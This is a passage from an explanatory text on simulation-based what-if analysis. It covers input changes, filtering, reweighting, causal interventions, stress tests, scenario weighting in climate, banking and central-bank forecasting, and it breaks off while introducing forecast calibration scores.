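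Switching methods would not fix this. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven methods, including Morris and Sobol, to two river models and one crop model. The methods mostly identified the same inputs as important. Newman and colleagues singled out setting the input ranges as critical for every method.

Even with sound ranges, a ranking is an average over all the values the inputs might take. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) divided the input space of a six-input model of two competing populations into 262,144 small regions and ranked the inputs in each. The ranking for the whole space held in only 1,526 regions, fewer than 1% of them, which made it the 53rd most common. An analyst who later learns that one input is near the top of its range should therefore recalculate the ranking.

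An easy precaution is to vary the distributions and check whether the ranking changes. Hart and Gremaud do this without new runs by reweighting the existing ones as if they had come from a slightly different distribution. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022), which uses a nuclear reactor accident as its example, assigns probabilities to the possible input distributions to find out which of them change the ranking and so deserve more research. For the outage model, it would be enough to repeat the calculation with a factor of 2 and a factor of 5 for the hours. The first-order index of the hours is 38% with the narrower range and 70% with the wider one. With the narrower range, the number of outages matters just as much as the hours.

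## How can the simulation answer what-if questions?

Rerunning the outage model with a narrower or wider range for the hours shows how much the result depends on one assumption. Managers usually ask other questions, such as what happens if outages become twice as common, or if the organisation replaces its oldest equipment. An analyst can change an input and rerun the model, keep only the saved runs that match the question, or give the saved runs new weights. All three methods are called what-if analysis, but they can give different answers from the same model.

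### Changing an input

Suppose the organisation fears that outages will double. The analyst raises the median number of outages from 4 to 8, keeps the range at a factor of 2 either side of the median, and leaves the other two inputs unchanged. The median loss rises to $4.0 million and the mean to $5.6 million. The chance that the loss exceeds $2.5 million rises from 39% to 72%, and the backup system now saves $3.1 million on average.

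Reusing the same random numbers in both versions of the simulation gives a more precise estimate of the change. In the five sample runs, every loss then doubles, and three of the five exceed the price of the system instead of two. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the increase in the mean is about $28,000 if both versions share random numbers, and about $62,000 if the second version uses new ones.

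The analyst still has to decide what else should change. If outages double because the equipment is wearing out, repairs will probably take longer too. Unless the analyst also raises the repair hours, the new loss estimate will be too low.

### Filtering the runs

The analyst could instead select the runs with about 8 outages from 10,000 saved runs. Roughly 310 have between 7.5 and 8.5. If the model draws the number of outages and their length independently, the median length in those runs is still 10 hours and the median loss is $4.0 million. If the logarithms of number and length have a correlation of 0.5, selecting runs by the number of outages also favors runs with longer outages, even though the analyst hasn't changed the lengths. The median length then rises to 17 hours and the median loss to $6.8 million.

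Analysts also use Monte Carlo filtering, in which they split the runs into successes and failures and compare the inputs of the two groups. They often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend filtering when the result is whether the project meets a threshold. Here are the runs from the independent outage model, split at the price of the backup system.

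| Input | Median when the loss is below $2.5 million | Median when it is above | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per outage | 7.3 | 16.6 | 0.60 |
| Number of outages | 3.5 | 4.9 | 0.34 |
| Cost per hour | $48,000 | $54,000 | 0.19 |

The inputs rank in the same order as they do by the sensitivity indices. With this many runs, even a gap of 0.03 would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than whether it is significant.

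Filtering runs by their results can create misleading correlations. Among the runs with losses above $2.5 million, the logarithms of outages and hours have a correlation of −0.42, although the computer drew them independently. A run with few outages reaches that loss only if they were long or expensive. An analyst who studied only these runs might wrongly conclude that frequent outages tend to be short. The same thing happens with real records if an organisation investigates only its most expensive years.

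### Reweighting the runs

When each run takes hours, the analyst may prefer to keep the old runs and count some of them more heavily. If p is the probability density that produced the runs and q is the one the analyst now wants, run i gets the weight

wᵢ = q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for its inputs. The new mean is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with yᵢ the result of run i, and the new chance of exceeding a threshold is the share of the total weight above it. Astronomers do this with published samples of what each gravitational-wave signal could have come from, because repeating the original analysis can take too much computing. A guide for them, Ashton (2025), in *Reconstructing and resampling*, also gives the usual measure of what the weighting costs, the effective sample size:

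n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With equal weights this is just the number of runs. If one run has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

In the doubled-outages scenario, the bell curve behind the number of outages moves up by 1.645 standard deviations, so a run whose number of outages corresponds to z on the old curve gets the weight exp(1.645z − 1.353). Of the five sample runs, run 3, with 7 outages, gets 75% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.7. In general, moving a normal input by s standard deviations reduces the effective sample size to a fraction exp(−s²) of the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, raising the median number of outages from 4 to 5 leaves about 7,600 effective runs, raising it to 8 leaves about 670, and raising it to 12 leaves 11. The number falls because the original simulation produced few runs under the conditions that the new question is about, and reweighting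 can't add more.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, 2018) warn that the formula rests on so many approximations that its result can hardly be called a reasonable estimate. The formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same effective sample size whatever quantity the analyst wants to calculate. In the doubled-outages scenario, the reweighted runs estimate the 72% chance about as accurately as 1,200 fresh runs would. They estimate the mean loss only about as accurately as 130 fresh runs would, because the runs with the biggest weights also tend to have the biggest losses.

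Filtering is reweighting with every weight set to 1 or 0, so n_eff is the number of runs kept. Filtering for more than 8 outages and an average length above 30 hours keeps only about 25 of 10,000 independent runs. *Probability measure changes in Monte Carlo simulation* (2018) notes that reweighting is impossible if the original distribution gave a value no chance. The runs that Timonen and colleagues saved therefore can't be reweighted to show what happens if clearer instructions prevent only 5% of repeat calls.

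Economists have used the effective sample size to compare a scenario with a forecast. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) describes the procedure, which draws a large sample from the forecast and then reweights it to represent each scenario. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, applied it to scenarios that Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007. One was a credit crunch in which the US economy would shrink by 0.4% the next year. The effective sample for that scenario was 14% of the draws from a forecast based on a survey of professional forecasters, but 37% of the draws from the New York Fed's gloomier internal forecast. So the effective sample size can also serve as a rough measure of how far a scenario lies from a forecast, although it isn't the scenario's probability.

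### Seeing a condition and bringing it about

With correlated inputs, the runs filtered to 8 outages gave a loss of $6.8 million, while fixing the number at 8 without changing the hours gave $4.0 million. The right figure depends on how the 8 outages come about. Suppose an organisation has records from 100 sites, half with old equipment and half with new.

| | Sites with many outages | Sites with few outages |
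|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 40, of which 28 have long outages | 10, of which 7 have long outages |
| New equipment | 10, of which 2 have long outages | 40, of which 8 have long outages |

Thirty of the 50 sites with many outages have long ones (60%), compared with 15 of the 50 sites with few outages (30%). Someone who learns that a site has few outages should therefore put the chance of long ones at 30%.

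Now suppose the organisation makes outages rare at every site by installing software updates less often. This does not change the equipment, so sites with old equipment still have a 70% chance of long outages and sites with new equipment a 20% chance, however many outages they have. As before, 45 sites in 100 will have long outages. The 30% was lower because sites with few outages mostly had new equipment.

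The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a quantity from outside, to distinguish it from observing that X happens to equal x. In the model, setting X means deleting whatever rule normally determines it and putting in the chosen value, while every other rule stays. If the analyst has measured the common cause, here the age of the equipment, a standard formula gives the answer from records alone. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) states it as

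P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z of the common cause. For the sites this is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45. Ordinary filtering would weight the two kinds of site by their shares among sites with few outages, 20% and 80%, and get 30%. The formula works only if Z covers all the common causes and is not itself a consequence of X.

If nobody had recorded the age of the equipment, the organisation would know only the 60% and the 30%. It could then explain those figures equally well by supposing that frequent outages exhaust the repair crew, so that each one takes longer to fix. In that case, making outages rare would cut the share of sites with long ones to 30%. A model fitted to the correlation between the frequency and length of outages would reproduce the records perfectly under either explanation. It could predict the length of outages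 at a site where someone had counted them, but not the effect of reducing their number. More records of the same two quantities wouldn't help with that, but a trial at some of the sites would, as would an engineer who knows why repairs take so long.

The difference between filtering and intervening can be large even without a hidden cause. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) gives a numerical example about mutations that build up in tumours. Mutation A occurs in half of tumours, and 70% of those then acquire mutation C. Among tumours without C, only 23% have A, because most tumours with A have gone on to get C. If a drug prevented C, 50% of tumours would still have A. A filter drops the cases with C and rescales the rest, so it gives 23%, which is correct for diagnosis but wrong for predicting the effect of the drug.

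In a simulation, the analyst can avoid the problem by drawing an input independently of everything that comes before it in the model. Filtering the runs on that input then gives the same answer as setting it, up to sampling error, for the same reason that a randomised trial works.

### Stress tests

A stress test is a what-if question about bad conditions. A bank might assume that share prices fall by 30% and calculate what it would lose. Conventional tests often shock one quantity in isolation, as Sparviero and Viola (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, complain, although shares would hardly fall that far without moving bond yields and exchange rates too. If the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, fixing one of them at s moves the expected value of another from μ₂ to

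μ₂ + (covariance of the two / variance of the first) × (s − μ₁)

In the outage model with a correlation of 0.5, fixing the number of outages at 8 raises the median length from 10 to 17.3 hours.

Sparviero and Viola also have a version that doesn't use the normal distribution. It finds past days when the shocked asset moved by about the required amount and averages the other assets' returns on those days. Since the shock may last for months, they first convert it into an equal return for each day. A 30% fall over 60 trading days is about 0.6% a day. Many past days had falls of about that size, but most were ordinary bad days that may reveal little about a crash. Sparviero and Viola allow for longer blocks, such as weeks or months, which would help but leave fewer cases to average.

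Both versions treat the shock as something observed, which suits a fall in share prices with the usual causes but suits a shock with an unusual cause less well. For example, if a faulty software update doubles the number of outages, there is no reason to expect repairs to take as long as they do at sites with worn-out equipment.

A reverse stress test starts from a bad outcome and looks for conditions that would produce it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommended such tests in 2009 to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks", according to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026). Sparviero and Viola also call their method a reverse stress test, but it starts with a shock to one asset. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (Zhou and Nolde, 2024) adopts a common definition,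 in which the test finds the most likely combination of inputs given that the loss exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a loss of $10 million would use up the organisation's reserves. If the three inputs are independent and lognormal, the most likely combination that multiplies to $10 million has the smallest sum of squared z values. Each input's z is then proportional to its σ, so the most uncertain input moves furthest. In this example, the most likely combination is 6.1 outages of 29 hours each, at $58,000 an hour.

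That one scenario is easy to explain to a board, but it covers only a small part of the possibilities. Among runs with a loss close to $10 million, the middle 90% have an average outage length between 15 and 55 hours. *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (2022) describes a way to derive the whole distribution of conditions that lead to the bad state and compare it with the original distribution. A simple approximation for the outage model is to keep only the runs with losses above $10 million, which are about 260 of 10,000.

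Either way, the search covers only what is in the model. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks to invent a geopolitical crisis that would lower their core capital ratio by three percentage points. About a quarter included a Middle East conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). In the trade press, Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, under a headline about failing to see the Strait. That criticism seems a little harsh, because the ECB had asked for the crisis most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely one.

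The weaknesses the ECB itself found seem more serious. Some banks needed enormous shocks to reach the target. This could mean they were safe or their models barely responded to shocks, and the reverse test alone can't show which. Others assumed they could sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices in the middle of the crisis (ECB, 2026). Many banks planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if every bank tries them at once.

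### When the options aren't in the model

A what-if question about an input is useful only if somebody can change that input. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, describe a case where this went wrong. Hyperion Robotics, a Finnish company that 3D-prints concrete building elements, wanted to cut its unit cost of €4,572. The analysts listed six inputs that could improve, such as the price of concrete and the printing speed, and changed them one at a time. The price of concrete had the largest effect on cost. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew values for all six inputs between their current and improved levels, and found that the improvements together could roughly halve the cost.

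The company could not tell from either result what to buy, because it could not choose a faster process or less waste directly. Buying a pump, for example, would change waste, labour, preparation time and productivity at once. Some purchases also depended on others, since the cheapest concrete required both the pump and a new mixer.

So the analysts added the purchases to the model. Each of 5,000 runs combined compatible upgrades at random, calculated their joint effect on the inputs, and added the investment, spread over three years at 5% interest, to the unit cost. The most influential upgrades are listed below, with the choice of concrete for comparison.

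| Upgrade | Price | What it changes | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | €100,000 | Waste, labour, preparation time, productivity | 49% |
| Second type of printing head | €100,000 | Waste, preparation time, space for output | 22% |
| Mixer | €90,000 | Price of self-compacting concrete; allows cheaper materials | 20% |
| Cheaper concrete | €40,000 | Price per ton | 3% |

Concrete had dropped from the top of the ranking to an index of almost zero, because most random combinations lacked the equipment for the cheapest kind. When the analysts kept only the runs with both the pump and the mixer, concrete's index rose to 92%, and the cheapest concrete brought the unit cost below €1,700. The pump removed nearly all of the printing head's large benefit, because both cut the same waste. Kozlova and colleagues recommended the pump, then the mixer, then the cheapest concrete, for a total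 of €230,000.

Filtering worked here because the computer had picked the pump and mixer at random, so the runs that included them did not differ systematically from the others in any other way. Filtering on the cheapest concrete would have been misleading because every run that used it also had the pump and the mixer, so the comparison would have attributed their savings to the concrete. The €1,700 has no range around it because the model treated the effect of each upgrade as certain. The company wanted to compare its options before adding uncertainty.

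Kozlova and colleagues warn against filtering on any choice that depends on how events turn out. In another of their cases, an equipment manufacturer can buy a firm that services and refurbishes equipment in two stages, completing the purchase only if the first stage goes well enough. Keeping only the runs with a completed purchase would exclude the futures in which the first stage went badly, making the deal look safer than it was. The manufacturer can decide in advance how well the first stage must go, so the analyst should group the runs by that rule and include the abandoned purchases. In that comparison, every version of the two-stage plan had a lower average value than buying the service firm all at once.

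## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

A what-if question has a separate answer for each set of conditions. At a price of $2.5 million, the backup system saves $0.3 million on average if outages continue as before and $3.1 million if they double. To combine these into one figure, the organisation has to say how likely the doubling is. Many professional scenario writers refuse to assign such probabilities, but some accounting rules require them.

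### Weighting two scenarios

Suppose the organisation gives the doubled-outages scenario a 20% probability and the base case 80%. These probabilities are scenario weights, and the combined results are averages:

expected loss = 0.8 × $2.82 million + 0.2 × $5.64 million = $3.4 million

chance of exceeding $2.5 million = 0.8 × 39% + 0.2 × 72% = 46%

Every further ten points of weight on the doubling add $0.28 million to the expected loss and about three points to the chance.

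To find a percentile of the combined distribution, the analyst pools 8,000 runs from the base case with 2,000 from the other scenario and sorts them together. Averaging the two scenarios' percentiles would give the wrong figure. Their 95th percentiles are $7.8 million and $15.6 million, which average $9.4 million with weights of 80% and 20%, but the 95th percentile of the combined distribution is $9.8 million.

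It is easy to count the same risk twice when giving scenarios probabilities. The base case already gives a 5% probability to more than 8 outages. If the organisation allowed for a doubling when it set that range, the 20% weight on the doubling scenario counts it again. The weights make sense only if the base case describes what happens when outages don't double.

### Break-even weights

At $2.5 million the weights don't affect the choice, because the system is worth buying in both scenarios. Suppose the supplier raises the price to $3.5 million. Buying then saves money on average only if the doubling has a weight of more than

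(3.5 − 2.82) / (5.64 − 2.82) = 24%

This is the break-even weight. The organisation only has to decide whether the doubling is more likely than about one in four, not whether it is 30% or 50% likely. If its engineers' guesses range from 5% to 15%, they all lead to the same decision about the purchase because they are all below the break-even weight, even though the highest is three times the lowest.

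With more scenarios, there is no single break-even figure. If we add a scenario in which outages halve and the expected loss is $1.41 million, the break-even probability of the doubling becomes 24% plus half the probability of the halving. For example, if the halving is 20% likely, the doubling must be more than 34% likely.

*The Scenario Culture* (2019), a survey of how planners use scenarios, suggests ranking them by plausibility when nobody can assign them probabilities. Even a ranking limits the expected loss. If the base case is at least as likely as the doubling, and the doubling at least as likely as the halving, the expected loss must be between $2.8 million and $4.2 million. The upper limit applies when the base case and the doubling are equally likely and the halving is impossible. The organisation could accept any price below that range and refuse any price above it without estimating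 the probabilities.

### Futures between and outside the scenarios

A weighted average can describe a future that no scenario contains. Suppose a steelworks that needs 100 megawatts of electricity has a 50% chance of opening in a town. The average extra demand is 50 megawatts, but a 50-megawatt power line would be too small if the steelworks opened and unnecessary if it didn't. Averaging is still the right way to compare the long-run costs of two power lines, provided the analyst works out each line's cost in each scenario before averaging the costs.

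Weights that add up to 100% also leave no probability for other outcomes. The organisation that splits its probability between the base case and the doubling implies that outages can't triple and that nobody will move its systems to another company's data centre. *The Scenario Culture* makes this point about energy planning, where a scenario typically specifies an electricity price for every future year. The real price will almost certainly not follow any of those paths, so it is hard to say what the probability of one would mean. Defining the scenarios as "high", "medium" and "low" prices covers more possibilities, but then someone has to decide which numbers to enter for "high".

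Another remedy is to add a "something else" scenario. If the organisation gives it a 10% probability and shrinks the other two weights in proportion, those two contribute $3.04 million to the expected loss. Nobody can simulate "something else", but if its expected loss is between zero and $20 million, the total is between $3.0 million and $5.0 million. That range includes the $3.5 million price, so even a 10% weight on the unknown leaves the purchase undecided.

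### The dispute over emissions

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without giving any of them a probability. In its next assessment, the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without saying which part of the range was more likely.

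The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 to presenting climate scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know whether warming of 5.8°C is a remote or a serious possibility, and that if experts don't estimate the odds, people who know less will. He expected many readers to treat every temperature in the projected range as equally likely. That would be wrong even if every scenario were equally likely, because more combinations of emissions and climate response lead to the middle of the range than to its ends.

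Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, and Arnulf Grübler, who had helped write them, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on political and social choices that nobody can sample. Expert guesses about those choices, they said, would look like scientific findings and hide how little anyone knew.

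The same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a calculation that gave the scenarios equal weight. Their 90% range for the warming was 1.7 to 4.9°C. Of the 40 scenarios, 17 belonged to a family with rapid economic growth and only 6 to one with slow and uneven growth. Equal weights therefore made the first family almost three times as likely as the second, simply because the modellers had written more versions of it.

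The IPCC also left probabilities off the next set of scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways. *The Scenario Culture* suggests this was because political behaviour over a century is hard to predict, and because the governments that make up the IPCC can change the odds themselves, partly in response to the scenarios. The second reason applies to any scenario whose readers control whether it happens. For example, an organisation shouldn't ask how likely it is to neglect its own equipment, because it can decide to maintain it.

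Without probabilities, many researchers treated the highest pathway, RCP8.5, as the expected result of doing nothing. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020, when the coal use that RCP8.5 assumes already looked improbable, and asked for likelihoods. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still gave no probabilities for its scenarios in general, but it described the likelihood of the highest ones as low. Detlef van Vuuren's team, which designed the newest set, has replaced the old top scenario, which they consider implausible, with a lower one, but they still don't publish probabilities.

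Schneider seems to have been right about how people would use the scenarios. Nakicenovic and Grübler's worry about false precision is also fair, but it doesn't rule out a rough statement such as "unlikely". Choosing which scenarios to publish already requires a rough judgement of probability. As *The Scenario Culture* points out, anyone who omits a scenario for being too unlikely has made that judgement without stating it.

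### Scenarios as a way to widen thinking

Business planners have a different reason for avoiding weights. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell showed managers a scenario in which the producing countries restricted supply and the price of oil jumped. The price did jump in 1973, but Wack used the scenarios to prepare managers rather than to make forecasts. He wanted them to question their assumption that oil would stay cheap and plentiful, and to notice early signs that it wouldn't.

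Planners in this tradition think assigning probabilities to scenarios would defeat their purpose. If the team had called the price jump 10% likely, a manager could have kept planning for the other 90%. Wack found that managers shown a high, a middle and a low scenario tended to adopt the middle one as their forecast, and he preferred scenarios that differed in kind. *The Scenario Culture* also recommends scenarios that challenge the conventional view, and repeats the common advice to use no more than three to five.

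Psychologists have found another reason to distrust the probabilities people assign to scenarios. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were on average about three times as high, although the second event can't happen without the first. A good scenario contains many such details, so people who have just read one may overestimate its probability.

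However, leaving out the probability doesn't stop readers from thinking a vivid scenario is more likely than it is. Shell's success with scenarios is also weak evidence, since companies whose scenarios led nowhere rarely write about them. The case against probabilities is strongest when managers are looking for threats they have overlooked. Once they have to spend money on one threat instead of another, they need some idea of which is more likely.

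### When a rule requires weights

Banks that follow the international accounting standard IFRS 9, in force since 2018, must assign probabilities to their scenarios. They have to set money aside for possible loan losses before any borrower misses a payment, and the amount must be unbiased and weighted by probability. Many banks calculate it from three to five economic scenarios.

Suppose a bank expects to lose $60 million on its loans in an upturn, $80 million in its central scenario and $250 million in a severe recession, and gives these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. It must set aside

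0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 250 = $108 million

which is 35% more than the loss in the central scenario because, as in the outage example, the losses are lopsided.

The standard doesn't prescribe the scenarios or their weights. If the bank moved ten percentage points of weight from the central scenario to the recession, it would have to set aside another $17 million, which would reduce its reported profit. The people who choose the weights therefore have an interest in the result. But a bank that used only its central scenario would face the same temptation, have less to show its auditors, and understate its losses.

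### Fan charts and the Bank of England

Central banks set interest rates using forecasts that are often wrong, and they have tried both giving probabilities and leaving them out. The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in 1996. These show a forecast, such as one for inflation, as shaded bands that widen into the future. The Bank draws them so that the actual figure should fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100. For many years its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could also skew the fan towards higher or lower inflation if it thought the risks were lopsided.

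After inflation rose far above the forecasts in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reported the advice that the fan charts "should be eliminated" and that the Bank should give its central forecast less prominence and use scenarios more. Bernanke found the charts hard to interpret, and they showed how much risk there was but not where it came from.

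The Bank of England started to publish scenarios regularly in November 2025. In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) replaced the central forecast with three scenarios, without giving them probabilities. In Scenario A, energy prices came down fairly soon and weak spending stopped firms and workers from reacting by raising prices and wages further. In Scenario B, energy stayed expensive for longer and firms and workers reacted modestly. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in both. Scenario C had a much larger energy shock and a strong reaction, and inflation passed 6% at the start of 2027.

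Two months later, Alan Taylor, a committee member, defended the older tools in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution or replace a view of where the economy is most likely to go. Fan charts at least reminded people how fragile a forecast is. Taylor blamed their poor reputation partly on the way the Bank had mixed statistics from past errors with ad hoc judgements.

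The Bank of England has since settled on a compromise. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November has a central projection again, with one scenario for higher inflation and one for weaker demand. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% in the first scenario and 3.6% in the second. The scenarios describe the effects of the war but have no probabilities. The report still includes fan charts, but their width depends only on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the committee no longer skews them, so their probabilities don't account for the war.

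In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios about US trade policy and no forecast, because it judged that any single forecast would be falsely precise. The New York Fed, by contrast, used to weight its internal scenarios by judgement and combine them into a full distribution.

### Deriving the weights from a forecast

Adrian and colleagues propose a method, the Scenario Synthesis, for calculating the weights instead of asking anyone for them. In the outage example, suppose good industry records show that 46% of comparable organisations lose more than $2.5 million. The chance of such a loss is 39% in the base case and 72% if outages double, so a weight of about 20% on the doubling reproduces the 46%. If the industry figure were 80%, no weight would work, because the chance is only 72% even if outages double. The organisation would then know that its scenarios were too mild.

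The Synthesis does this for a whole distribution:

1. Choose a reference distribution, which is the best available forecast of the result with all its probabilities. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or experts' judgement.
2. Turn each scenario into a distribution. If its authors gave only one figure, take the distribution around the central forecast and slide it along until its middle matches that figure.
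3. Mix the distributions, using weights that add up to 1.
4. Adjust the weights until the mixture is as close as possible to the reference.

To measure closeness, Adrian and colleagues use

∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

where p is the reference and f the mixture. Imagine drawing a value from the reference and asking someone who knows both curves which one it came from. If they name each curve with a probability proportional to its height at that value, the formula gives the share of wrong answers. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two curves are identical and the person can only toss a coin.

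They tested the method on the Federal Reserve's scenarios of December 2007, when the United States was entering a deep recession. They used each of the two growth forecasts in turn as the reference. The survey of professional forecasters put the chance that the economy would shrink over the following year at 7%, while the New York Fed, which was in daily contact with the financial markets, put it at 25%.

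| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, survey as reference | Weight, New York Fed as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1.3% | 31% | 24% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 1% | 24% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 31% | 24% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 31% | 24% |
| Greater cost pressures | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Interest rates as markets expect | 1.6% | 3% | 3% |

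The credit crunch gets almost no weight with one reference and 24% with the other, so the choice of reference largely decides whether the scenario looks important. The 24% also needs careful interpretation, because Adrian and colleagues don't allow any scenario to outweigh the central forecast. Three scenarios in that column have hit this limit and have exactly the same weight as the central forecast. Without the limit, their weights would probably differ.

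Even the best mixture matched the New York Fed's distribution poorly, with a closeness of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the central forecast alone. The mixture gave too small a chance of a severe contraction because both pessimistic scenarios were mild, and the recession turned out worse than either.

Adrian and colleagues offer two remedies for when the scenarios can't cover the reference. The first is to add a wide distribution called a "backstop". Its median is the median of the scenarios' medians, its 15th percentile is the lowest of their 15th percentiles, and its 85th percentile is the highest of their 85th percentiles. For the six alternative scenarios in the table, that gives a median growth of 1.4% and a range of −1.6% to 3.1%, about twice as wide as the range of the central forecast. A backstop improves the fit, but it doesn't describe events that a policymaker could act on. The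 second remedy is to find where the mixture falls short and write a new scenario for that region, such as a financial crisis in which falling asset prices force banks to sell, which pushes prices down further.

Adrian and colleagues say that the weights are generally not the probabilities of the scenarios. They would be if every distribution came from the same model and the scenarios covered all the possibilities without overlapping. In their results for December 2018, a scenario with a foreign slowdown got a weight of 17% when they matched growth alone and 38% when they matched growth and inflation together. These weights can't both be the probability of a foreign slowdown, because that probability doesn't depend on which of the slowdown's effects an economist looks at.

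Bank of England staff applied the method to the three scenarios of April 2026 in *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026), using a survey of firms' inflation expectations as the reference. Scenario B got nearly two-thirds of the weight, Scenario C a third, and Scenario A almost none. The mixture covered 99% of the inflation risks in the survey, compared with 87% to 89% without Scenario C. This difference is a good argument for having published Scenario C, despite its alarming content.

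They also matched the interest rates a model recommended in each scenario to the rates implied by financial markets. This time Scenario C got two-fifths of the weight, and the mixture had two peaks, one at the similar rates in A and B and one at the higher rates in C. The average is a poor summary of such a distribution because it can fall between the peaks. By November the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% in mid-2027, higher than in A or B but lower than peak inflation in C, so the economy may follow none of the three scenarios.

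The method is useful for checking a set of scenarios, but much less useful when data are scarce, because it needs a trustworthy distribution to start from. An organisation with such a distribution for its outage losses could decide about the backup system without weighting any scenarios.

### Can the uncertainty be quantified at all?

The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that probabilities help much. His *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026) responds to the economist Charles Manski, who wants governments to publish ranges with their forecasts. Recht objects that the probability attached to such a range depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and that only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty on Manski's list can be quantified. It is also unclear how a range would change a decision, except in simple cases such as whether to carry an umbrella. Recht thinks people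 would rather know what to do if the forecast is wrong.

The usual reply is that a choice implies some weighting anyway, which is also how Bayesians respond to probability bounds. If the organisation goes by average cost and refuses the backup system at $3.5 million, it implicitly puts a weight of less than 24% on the doubling. The Bank of England's interest-rate decision of April 2026 seems to support this. The Bank had published no probabilities, yet in the minutes, part of its *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026*, most members explained their votes by saying which scenarios they found likely. Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on Scenario B and some on C. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally and didn't completely rule out C.

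But a choice usually rules out some weights and leaves a wide range of others, much as a refusal at $3.5 million is compatible with any weight from zero to 24%. The same minutes record that Bailey and Ramsden both voted to leave interest rates unchanged, as did six others. Those six included Taylor, who leaned towards something close to Scenario A, and Catherine Mann, who expected firms and workers to react more strongly than the scenarios assumed, a view that can't be expressed as weights on A, B and C. Some members also wanted to wait for more evidence, which can be sensible with many different weights.

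Break-even weights answer part of Recht's objection, because they show what a probability would have to be to change the decision. The contingency plans that Recht asks for often don't need probabilities. Several committee members said they would respond forcefully if Scenario C happened, and they didn't need to know its likelihood to say so. The organisation could likewise refuse the backup system now and agree to reconsider if it has more than two outages in the first year. But if the supplier charged $100,000 to hold the price until then, the organisation would have to judge whether a doubling was likely enough to justify the fee.

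## How often do real outcomes fall inside the simulated ranges?

In five years the organisation can check whether the loss from its outages fell inside the simulated 90% range of $0.51 million to $7.8 million, but it will learn very little from one comparison. Researchers have made many such comparisons for oil fields, public projects, energy markets and epidemics. In most of their records, far more outcomes fell outside the ranges than the stated probabilities imply.

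### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. If 62 of 80 outcomes fall inside their 90% ranges, coverage is 78%. The measure is simple but easy to manipulate. A forecaster can get 90% coverage with uninformative forecasts by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one.

The probability integral transform uses the whole distribution and is the share of runs that lie below the actual outcome. If the outages cost $4.0 million, 80% of the runs lie below that, so the value is 0.80. When forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall in each tenth of their distributions one time in ten, so the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values bunch at both ends, the distributions are too narrow. If they bunch at one end, the forecasts are too high or too low.

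Suppose that in ten forecasts, the share of simulated values below the real outcome is 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.85, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between these shares and an even spread. Here the gap is 0.35, because half the shares are at or below 0.15. Ten calibrated forecasts produce a gap above 0.41 about 5% of the time, so the test doesn't reject these. Yet five of the ten outcomes lie outside their 90% ranges, and calibrated forecasts would miss five or more less than 0.2% of the time. The test is weak near 0 and 1, where the shares cluster when ranges are too narrow.

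The interval score rewards narrow ranges and punishes misses:

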